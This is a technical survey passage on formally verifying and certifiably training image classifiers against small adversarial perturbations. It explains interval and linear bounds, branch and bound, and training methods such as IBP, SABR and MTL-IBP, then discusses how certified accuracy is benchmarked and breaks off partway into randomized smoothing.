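Mangal and colleagues had defended norm balls two years earlier. They treat resistance to tiny changes as a minimum requirement for use where security matters, and note that the same mathematics extends to some other changes. For example, a verifier can limit the angle of a rotation instead of the pixel values. A broader notion of similarity would be hard to formalise. If a second network judged whether two images look alike, an attacker could try to fool both networks.

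Their strongest argument is about certificates issued while the system is running. The system checks each new input and gives no answer unless it can certify that the network classifies every image within ε of that input the same way. If an attacker moved the original image by at most ε, the certificate for the altered image also covers the original, so the attack has not changed the network's answer, though that answer may have been wrong from the start. The check has to be fast, and an attacker can still disrupt the system by submitting inputs it cannot certify.

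Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee for an attacker who stays within the certified limit. The disagreement is over whether real attackers stay within it, and whether users will understand that the guarantee depends on this. The limit is easier to justify for sensor noise of known size than for an attacker, who can make a larger change or a different kind of change.

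## Verifying a given network and training a verifiable one

After choosing a property to prove, formal-methods researchers usually take the network as fixed and improve the prover, while machine-learning researchers often change the network until a prover that needs little compute succeeds. Both approaches need a lower bound on the margin, and a very small network is enough to show how to compute one.

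Suppose that a network with two classes has a single input x, two ReLU units and the margin

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The original input is 0 and the radius is 1, so x can be anything from −1 to 1. Because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, the margin is 1.5 − |x|. Its minimum is 0.5, at x = −1 and x = 1, so the network is robust. A verifier can't use this simplification and must work from the weights.

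### Intervals

The intervals that interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps for the units of a layer together form a box. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a box by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer that computes Wz + b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. A ReLU turns an interval from l to u into one from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

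In the example, the input box has centre 0 and radius 1. The first layer has weights 1 and −1, so each unit receives a value between −1 and 1, and each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, an interval with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The last layer has two weights of −1 and a constant of 1.5, so the margin's interval has centre 0.5 and radius 1, which puts the margin between −0.5 and 1.5. Since the lower bound is negative, IBP cannot prove that the margin is positive.

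A margin of −0.5 would require both ReLUs to output 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x. For radius R, IBP's lower bound is 1.5 − 2R, so it can prove robustness only for radii below 0.75, although the network is robust up to 1.5.

IBP is fast, since it requires about as much computation as running the network twice, but its bounds become looser with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers in trained networks multiplied the radius of a box by between 10 and 100.

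### Linear bounds

A linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two lines. The upper one is the top edge of Ehlers's triangle, and for an input v between a negative l and a positive u,

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, so

m(x) ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

The two x terms cancel, and the bound proves robustness. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes each layer's lines into those of the next until only the original inputs remain. This procedure, called backsubstitution, preserves the dependence between units, which intervals lose.

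The bound is exact here, but it often isn't, and it can depend on the slope λ. If one sign changes, the margin becomes 1.5 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals 1.5 − x and still has a minimum of 0.5. The verifier now needs a lower line for ReLU(−x), which is −λx, and the lower bound on the margin becomes 0.5 − λ. The verifier can therefore prove robustness with a slope of 0 but not with a slope of 0.5 or more.

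Two well-known methods, CROWN (published at NeurIPS in 2018) and DeepPoly (published at the programming-languages conference POPL in 2019), choose the same slopes. Both set λ to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. Balauca, Müller and colleagues describe the two methods as mathematically identical in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024).

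### Branch and bound

Neither kind of bound is complete, because a negative result leaves the question open. Branch and bound makes it complete by splitting the problem:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, the network is robust.
2. Run an attack. If it finds a negative margin, the network is not robust.
3. If neither step settles the question, split the region in two. Either cut the range of one input, or assume that a particular ReLU is on in one part and off in the other.
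4. Repeat the procedure on each part, discarding those with a positive lower bound, until none remain or an attack succeeds.

In the example, IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin over the whole region, and no attack can find a margin below 0.5, so the verifier splits the region at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The other half is symmetric, so after the split even the crudest bounds are enough for a proof.

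Splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them, as in ACAS Xu. Halving the range of each of an image's 3,072 inputs would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts. Verifiers for images therefore usually split on ReLUs, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. The search must end, because once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and a solver can find its minimum exactly. But splitting on each further ReLU can double the number of parts. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits but require more computation on each part.

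### Why exact verification is hard

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but a proposed counterexample is quick to check. The hardness proof reduces 3SAT to this problem. 3SAT is the standard hard problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "p or q or not r", holds.

A network can encode this problem with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(r − p − q) then outputs 1 if the condition above fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit per condition, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 for each input x excludes these values, because the expression is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether some input meets all these requirements can therefore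 solve 3SAT.

Katz and colleagues argued in their 2017 paper on Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one layer and simple specifications. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proved a polynomial bound on the size of counterexamples, which an earlier argument had lacked. Without this bound, a counterexample made of real numbers could be too long to write down, let alone check quickly.

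These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to verify. Reluplex exploits this by postponing splits. In the worked example, a counterexample would need a + b to be at least 1.5, where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). If the solver at first ignores the ReLUs and requires only that a and b lie between 0 and 1, it might propose x = 0, a = 1 and b = 0.5. But ReLU(0) is 0, so a is wrong. Changing x to 1 repairs a, but b must then be 0, and the sum falls to 1. When repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits at x = 0. In both halves the sum is at most 1, so there is no counterexample.

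Katz and colleagues also tightened the bounds on each ReLU during the search, which can fix the ReLU's state without a split. When a combination of states failed, they analysed the conflict so that the search would not repeat it.

### How α,β-CROWN combines bounds and search

α,β-CROWN applies branch and bound to the linear bounds of CROWN. The α in its name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, called λ above. CROWN sets each slope by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. In the example with the changed sign, where the bound is 0.5 − λ, this would drive λ towards 0.

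The β refers to multipliers that account for splits. Suppose a branch assumes x ≤ 0 and the lower bound on its margin is 0.5 − x. Over the full range from −1 to 1, this bound has a minimum of −0.5 at x = 1, which the branch excludes. The verifier can add βx for any β ≥ 0, because βx is never positive within the branch and so cannot raise the bound above the true margin. With β = 1, the bound becomes 0.5 everywhere, which verifies the branch. Without the multiplier, the verifier would have to solve a separate linear program to use the assumption that x ≤ 0.

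These calculations consist mostly of matrix operations, which graphics processors (GPUs) can perform quickly for many branches at once. According to the team's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, the verifier also uses cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations of values. In the worked example, a + b ≤ 1 would be a cutting plane, because it holds for every allowed x and excludes the case a = b = 1 that made the interval bound fail. For smaller networks, the team passes the tightened bounds to a mixed-integer solver, which treats each ReLU's state as a yes-or-no variable.

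### Training on the worst case

Certified training applies the same kinds of bound before the network is finished. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network favours a wrong class. With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Robust training aims to minimise the worst-case loss,

maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of loss(f(x′), y),

averaged over the training examples. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so researchers approximate it from one side or the other.

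Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by an attack, which cannot exceed the maximum. Certified training uses a lower bound on the margin, which gives an upper bound on the loss. In the worked example, the loss is 0.20 at the original input and 0.47 in the true worst case. An attack that reaches x = 1 finds this worst case. The IBP margin of −0.5 gives a loss of 0.97, so training on it penalises the network for an error that no input can cause.

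Gowal and colleagues found that training on IBP bounds from the start was unstable, so they began with a radius of 0 and raised it gradually while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case bound. IBP was fast enough for them to train networks with up to 230,000 hidden units. After training, they used an exact solver for the smaller task of checking each test image, with a limit of ten minutes per image. If the solver and a linear relaxation both failed, they counted the image as attackable.

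### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

IBP's upper bound can be far above the true worst-case loss, so training on it constrains the network more than robustness requires. Müller and colleagues reduced this effect with SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions). SABR first runs an attack to find a point with a high loss. It then places a small box near that point, inside the original region, and applies IBP only to this box. The box has radius λε, where λ is its size relative to the original region.

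If the attack on the worked example finds x = 1 and λ is 0.2, the box runs from 0.6 to 1. ReLU(−x) is 0 throughout the box, so IBP gives a margin of 0.5 and the exact worst-case loss of 0.47. If λ is 0.6, the box runs from −0.2 to 1, the margin bound falls to 0.3 and the loss rises to 0.55. SABR becomes ordinary IBP training when λ is 1, because the box covers the whole region, and adversarial training when λ is 0, because the box shrinks to a point.

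MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, interpolates between the same two extremes more directly:

loss = (1 − w)·(adversarial loss) + w·(verified loss),

where the verified loss comes from IBP and w lies between 0 and 1. With w at 0.1, the worked example has a loss of 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.52.

Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP guarantees an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The worst input may lie outside SABR's box, and a small w can make the MTL-IBP loss lower than the true maximum. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier issues them after training. The training loss only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

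De Palma and colleagues expected the ability to tune the mixture to matter more than an accurate estimate of the worst-case loss. Their experiments supported this, as closer estimates did not always produce a better balance of clean accuracy and robustness. The best w also depends on the verifier. A stronger verifier can certify networks trained with a smaller w, which preserves more clean accuracy. Better verifiers for fixed networks therefore also help researchers who train networks to be verifiable. Kaulen and colleagues found that SABR generally did better than MTL-IBP when clean accuracy had priority, and worse when certification did.

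### Why loose intervals train better

IBP usually gives looser bounds than CROWN on a given network, but training with IBP tends to produce networks that can be certified on more inputs. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional digit classifier with five kinds of bound at a radius of 0.3. The network trained with IBP was certified on 86.8% of test images, compared with 70.2% for the one trained with CROWN.

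They compared IBP with hBox, which is provably tighter on every network. hBox certifies every input that IBP does, so with perfect optimisation it could never do worse. It nevertheless did worse, reaching only 83.7%, so the problem had to be in how training finds the weights.

One of the two obstacles Jovanović and colleagues identified is discontinuity in the bound as the network's parameters change. Consider the output 1 + ReLU(x + c), where x lies between −1 and 1 and c is a parameter adjusted in training. While c is at or just below 0, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0 and gives the correct lower bound of 1. As soon as c rises above 0, the slope switches to 1 and the bound drops to c, which is almost 0, although the true minimum is still 1. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which does not reflect this drop. IBP gives a bound of 1 whether c is just below or just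 above 0.

The other obstacle is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. When the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, IBP bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN's upper lines contain the fraction u/(u − l), and successive layers compound such fractions into ratios of high-degree polynomials. For a network with three linear layers, two ReLU layers and 100 units in each, the paper's formula gives a worst-case degree of 60,000. Complicated functions of this kind can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

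The early evidence for this explanation was mainly that every tighter method tested was discontinuous, sensitive or both. Attempts to repair one property often damaged another, and none of the repaired methods beat IBP. Balauca and colleagues later tested the explanation directly by smoothing the loss. They averaged it over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens local optima, and certified all networks with the same complete verifier. With this smoothing, DeepPoly overtook standard IBP training on small networks at small radii. It remained behind on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so discontinuity and sensitivity do not explain the whole effect. Computing DeepPoly bounds throughout training was also still computationally infeasible for the 17-million-parameter network that researchers usually use.

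A further explanation is that IBP is loose on ordinary networks but fairly tight on networks trained with it. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) define tightness as the width of the smallest possible box around the outputs divided by the width of IBP's box. In the worked example, the true margin spans 1 and IBP's interval spans 2, so the tightness is 0.5. On one CIFAR-10 architecture at a radius of 2/255, they measured an average tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after IBP training.

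This fit restricts what a network can compute. Mao and colleagues proved that IBP is exact for a network with two linear layers only if, for each input and output, the nonzero products of weights along all connecting paths have the same sign. The worked example violates this condition because the path through ReLU(x) has the product −1 and the path through ReLU(−x) has the product 1. The output of a ReLU network that met the condition could not both rise and fall as x increased, so the network could not represent 1.5 − |x|.

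The restriction becomes severe in larger networks. If two linear layers together map d inputs to d outputs and no combined weight is zero, exact IBP leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. Mao and colleagues also found that adding width helped certified training more than adding depth. In one experiment, IBP-certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Their results explain why IBP training works and why it reduces clean accuracy. They also explain the success of SABR, whose smaller boxes reduce how closely the network must fit the intervals.

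### Network size and clean accuracy

The standard objections are that complete verifiers work only on small networks and that certified training produces networks that are worse at their task. The first objection is partly out of date, as the network sizes in the 2026 competition show.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
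| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

These are the sizes of the networks that organisers gave to the tools, which did not solve every instance. Parameter counts also exaggerate the progress, because some VGGNet16 instances change only one pixel and the image generators have only five inputs. The number of ReLUs whose state remains uncertain is a better guide to difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team cut the vision transformer to two or three layers to make verification possible. The original base-size version has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the reduced versions.

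How a network was trained can matter more than its size. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer architecture by several methods and checked the resulting networks with a complete verifier, MN-BaB. After adversarial training on handwritten digits, attacks at a radius of 0.1 failed on about 99% of test images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. After IBP training, it certified more than 98% of the test set. Ten images are a small sample, but the same failure occurred with adversarially trained networks in all five combinations of dataset and radius. Even the competition's larger networks partly depend on certified training, since the CIFAR-100 classifiers were trained with CROWN bounds.

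The objection about clean accuracy is harder to dismiss, although the loss varies with the task. On handwritten digits, the better methods lose less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary training of the same architecture reached a clean accuracy of 91%, adversarial training 89%, MTL-IBP 79% and IBP 67%. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by only two or three points, so most of the loss comes from making robustness provable. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy fell to 54%.

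Researchers are still reducing this loss of clean accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses distillation, in which one network learns partly by imitating another. On TinyImageNet, the method achieved the highest certified accuracy of those compared and substantially better clean accuracy than earlier certified training without distillation.

For large image classifiers, the accuracy lost by training for verifiability is currently the more serious problem, because better verifiers alone have not made ordinary networks provable. For small controllers, there is little reason to give up accuracy, since several tools can settle every instance of the ACAS Xu benchmark without retraining the networks. An auditor who receives a finished network may have to verify it as it is, since only its developer can retrain it.

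## Certified accuracy and how it is reported

Machine-learning papers usually condense a network's guarantees into one percentage. Take a test set of N images x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N. For a network f, a verifier V, a time limit T and a perturbation radius ε, certified accuracy is

CA(f, V, T, ε) = (1/N) · #{ i : within time T, V proves that f gives the label yᵢ to every x′ in B(xᵢ, ε) },

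where # counts the images that meet the condition. The ball includes xᵢ itself, so a certified image is always one that the network classifies correctly. If the verifier runs out of time or answers "unknown", the image lowers certified accuracy exactly as much as a counterexample would. Papers on randomized smoothing report a figure with the same name, but its guarantees hold only with high probability.

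True robust accuracy is the share of images on which the network really is robust, whether or not anyone can prove it. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which a particular attack finds no counterexample. If the verifier is sound, then

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, because a sound verifier never certifies an input that has a counterexample. The true robust accuracy is at most the accuracy measured under attack, because an attack can miss counterexamples, but any it finds are real. Better verifiers raise certified accuracy and better attacks lower accuracy under attack, which narrows the range that contains the true value.

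Ten imaginary test images show how the four numbers come apart.

| Images | Unperturbed image | Attack | Verifier | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | correct | finds nothing | proof | robust |
| 6 | correct | finds nothing | timeout | robust |
| 7 | correct | finds nothing | timeout | not robust |
| 8 | correct | counterexample | counterexample | not robust |
| 9–10 | wrong | not needed | not needed | not robust |

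Clean accuracy is 80%, accuracy under attack 70%, true robust accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 50%. With a longer time limit, the verifier might prove that image 6 is robust and image 7 is not, which would raise certified accuracy to 60%. A verifier that used only intervals might prove robustness for just two images, giving a certified accuracy of 20% for the same network. A larger radius cannot raise true robust accuracy, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

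Undecided images have to count as failures. If a researcher left out images 6 and 7, the result would be five out of eight, or 62.5%, which is higher than the true robust accuracy.

### One network, several percentages

The choice of verifier can change certified accuracy more than the choice of training method. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by six methods and checked each network with intervals, with the tighter but still incomplete bounds of CROWN-IBP, and with the complete verifier MN-BaB. At a radius of 2/255, four of the networks had these results, in per cent:

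| Training method | Intervals | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.9 | 54.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| SABR | 12.1 | 44.8 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6 | 23.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 |

The IBP network has the highest certified accuracy and the MTL-IBP network the lowest when verified with interval bounds, but the order reverses with MN-BaB. The difference comes partly from ReLUs that could be on or off within the perturbation ball. Interval bounds cannot determine the state of 3.4% of the ReLUs in the MTL-IBP network, compared with 1.3% in the IBP network. A complete verifier such as MN-BaB can resolve these ReLUs by analyzing the on and off cases separately.

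The last two columns show the most that a better verifier could add to certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy of the MTL-IBP network lies between 64.4% and 67.7%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 percentage points. For the IBP network, it could add at most 0.1 points.

The choice of complete verifier has little effect on certified accuracy when the verifiers have enough time. In another CIFAR-10 comparison, at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the verifiers MN-BaB and OVAL both certified the same 6,436 of 10,000 images, and only one of them certified another 15.

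For networks without certified training, the range between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be too wide to show how robust a network is. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks at 2/255 on 73.3% of the test images. With up to 600 seconds per image, the OVAL verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500.

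The choice of test images also affects certified accuracy. CTBENCH reports about zero for adversarially trained networks, but that figure is based on only ten images. De Palma obtained 17.4% on the first 500 TinyImageNet images with a similarly trained network. At that rate, ten randomly chosen images would all fail certification about 15% of the time, so CTBENCH's figure may be too low for TinyImageNet.

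Even 500 images can give a poor estimate of certified accuracy. On a reduced version of ImageNet, one of De Palma's certifiably trained networks had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images, while six networks trained in the same way averaged 14.1% on the whole test set. A random sample of that size would rarely be off by more than about three points, so the first 500 images are probably harder than most. On TinyImageNet, the first 500 images were easier, with a certified accuracy of 32.6% compared with an average of 27.6% on the whole test set.

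### CTBENCH and the older methods

Certifying a single network can take days. Mao and colleagues needed about 75 hours for the MTL-IBP network in the table above. Because certification takes so long, researchers introducing a new method often copied older methods' results from earlier papers, even if those papers had used a different verifier or time limit. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers also systematically under-tuned their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training.

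Earlier researchers also trained each network with three random seeds and published only the best result. If results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.68 points, so publishing only the best result would add about 0.6 points. That is more than the difference between most methods at 8/255, where five of the six averaged between 34.9% and 35.3% certified accuracy.

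CTBENCH puts the six methods into one code library and tests them under the same conditions. Its headline results all use one fixed seed, and its appendix gives averages over three seeds.

Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread over a batch of training images. Some programs split a batch into smaller pieces to save memory and used statistics from the pieces. Others changed the statistics between computing the ordinary loss and the robust loss, so the two losses were effectively computed for different networks. These errors were visible only in the code, and the second prevented researchers from training on a mixture of the two losses.

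Almost every method improved, and the older ones often gained the most. For handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, IBP's certified accuracy rose from a published 93.10% to 93.80%, while the best figure for a recent method rose from 93.62% to 93.95%. The lead over IBP shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead fell from 0.47 points to 0.13. At 2/255 it fell only from 10.4 points to 8.4, so most of that advantage was real.

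Mao and colleagues say they cannot generally separate the effect of the corrected code from that of better tuning. In the one case they examined, IBP on digits, the corrected code reached 93.18% with the old settings, and better tuning added the remaining 0.62 points.

Some gains in certified accuracy came with lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean accuracy fell below the published figure for five of the six methods. MTL-IBP gained 1.2 points of certified accuracy and lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy, which may reflect a different trade-off between the two rather than better training. Mao and colleagues aimed for the highest certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as a bonus.

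### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that researchers should compare the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy that each method offers. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates.

For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the Pareto front includes a network with 83.1% clean and 60.0% certified accuracy and another with 79.9% and 64.5%. A user could reasonably prefer either, since each is better on one measure. The second is better on both measures than the network in the original SABR paper, which had 79.2% and 62.8%.

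To find the fronts, Kaulen and colleagues tuned ten settings shared by all methods and two to four specific to each. The search began with random configurations, then used the results to build statistical models of both accuracies and choose the configuration expected to extend the front the most. Each method had three runs of 100 trials on each benchmark.

Complete verification of every trial would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues estimated certified accuracy during the search with incomplete verifiers. They tried intervals first, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN, using each later method only on images that remained unproved. After the search, they ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on the networks from the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Where the front contained several nearly identical networks, they tested only one.

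Incomplete verification is a less reliable substitute for complete verification with some methods than with others. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the networks on each front ranked in nearly the same order under both, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1. At 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP, the method whose networks depend most on a complete verifier. The search may therefore have rejected networks that α,β-CROWN could have certified well, and the true fronts may be better than those it found.

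The table below gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in per cent. For each method, Kaulen and colleagues listed two configurations next to the published results, and the last column shows the configuration with the higher certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier papers | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
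| | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| | SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
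| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.9 / 17.9 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.6 / 17.9 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP is the better of the two older methods. MTL-IBP's lead over it in certified accuracy falls from 9.3 points in the earlier papers to 7.3 in CTBENCH and 3.6 after the search. Tuning does not explain the whole change, because Kaulen and colleagues also used a slower but better variant of CROWN-IBP on this dataset.

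At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and IBP is among the best choices for a user who wants high clean accuracy. Progress in certified accuracy at this radius has nearly stopped, with a 2021 version of IBP reaching 35.0% and the best network in the 2026 search reaching 35.7%. The limit may be specific to ReLU networks, since SortNet, an architecture that restricts how fast its output can change, had already reached 40.4%.

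On TinyImageNet, the search shows that recent methods had made more progress than the published figures suggested. SABR gained 10 points of clean accuracy and almost 8 points of certified accuracy over its CTBENCH result. One likely reason is the size of the small box that SABR trains on. CTBENCH, which mostly kept the values from earlier papers, set the box's radius to 40% of the full radius, while the configuration in the table used 0.2%. A shared code library made the comparison more consistent but did not ensure that every method was well tuned.

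Gowal and colleagues had mixed the ordinary loss into IBP training, but later papers dropped it. Kaulen and colleagues found that restoring it was crucial for the best compromises between standard and certified accuracy, which meant that researchers had been comparing new methods with weakened versions of the old ones.

### What a single configuration can show

One published network is enough to show that its combination of clean and certified accuracy is achievable. To show that one training method is better than another, a researcher must also know how well the other performs when given equal effort, which a figure copied from an earlier paper does not establish.

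*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also from June 2026, illustrates the problem. It compares one configuration of its method, AD-CERT, with single results mostly from CTBENCH. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, at 28.2%, but the MTL-IBP network from the Pareto study reaches 30.7% with almost the same clean accuracy.

The same paper shows how much a result can depend on the set-up. CC-Dist, De Palma's distillation method, has a published certified accuracy of 64.6% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but it reached 59.8% when the AD-CERT team trained it in their own set-up with a different teacher network. They acknowledge that more tuning might reduce the gap.

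De Palma improved on copied figures with less computation than a full Pareto search requires. He trained CC-Dist and CC-IBP, the method it extends, six times each on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CC-Dist averaged 64.43% certified accuracy and CC-IBP averaged 63.51%, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. At 8/255, the averages were 35.05% and 34.89%, and the intervals were too wide to show a clear difference. Repeating the training helps separate a real improvement from a lucky seed, but it cannot reveal that a method has poor settings.

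### What a Pareto comparison costs and omits

For the four methods on TinyImageNet, the search took about 5,400 hours and complete verification another 1,700, equivalent to almost ten months on one high-end GPU. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took longer than the search, about 3,900 hours compared with 900. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that needing this much computing time could restrict this research to groups with large computing facilities.

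Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10 reduced verification time for SABR from 1,585 hours to 227. Certified accuracy fell somewhat, but the fronts contained mostly the same configurations. Long limits therefore matter mainly for reporting the highest possible certified accuracy, and much less for deciding which method is better.

The fronts have statistical weaknesses too. The search trained each configuration only once, so a configuration could make the front through a lucky run. When Kaulen and colleagues trained the selected configurations with three seeds, some dominated others, and the standard deviation reached 0.5 points. They treat differences of less than 0.5 points from earlier results as insignificant. By this rule, MTL-IBP's lead over SABR in the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (64.6% compared with 64.5%) is also insignificant.

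A more serious problem is that researchers in this field commonly tune on the test set, which inflates the results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, using a fifth of the training images for tuning and the test set only for the final evaluation. Every front became worse at 2/255, and most did at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop, but published percentages probably overstate how well these methods would perform on new images.

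The comparison also covers only one type of change to the input and mainly one network architecture. Each front applies to a single radius and does not show which images have certificates. In CTBENCH's CIFAR-10 experiment at 2/255, all six networks had certificates for 4,311 of the 10,000 images, and no network had one for 2,350. If their failures had been independent, these numbers would have been about 507 and 35. Some images are evidently hard for every method, and the methods' results differ only on the remaining third of the images.

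The two accuracies also don't measure how long it takes to obtain a certificate. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, α,β-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image for the MTL-IBP networks on the front and 7 seconds for the IBP networks. For a system that must certify each input as it arrives, intervals may be the only check that is fast enough. CTBENCH's IBP network would then be the better choice, because intervals alone certify 54% of its test images, compared with less than 1% for CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network.

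## Guarantees that hold with high probability

The verifiers described so far work through a network layer by layer, so its size and architecture limit what they can prove. Randomized smoothing only has to run the network, so it works with networks of any size and type. But its certificates have a small chance of being wrong, and they apply to a majority vote over many runs instead of a single run.

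Lecuyer and colleagues used an early version of randomized smoothing, based on differential privacy, to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, but their bound was loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the best possible bound for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Let f be any classifier, which this method calls the base classifier. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

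g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

Suppose that f chooses the top class, A, with probability p, and that p is above one half. Then g also returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

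The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the known value of p. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Class A loses the most votes if the boundary between A and the other classes is flat and at a right angle to the shift. After a shift of length d, its share of the vote is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

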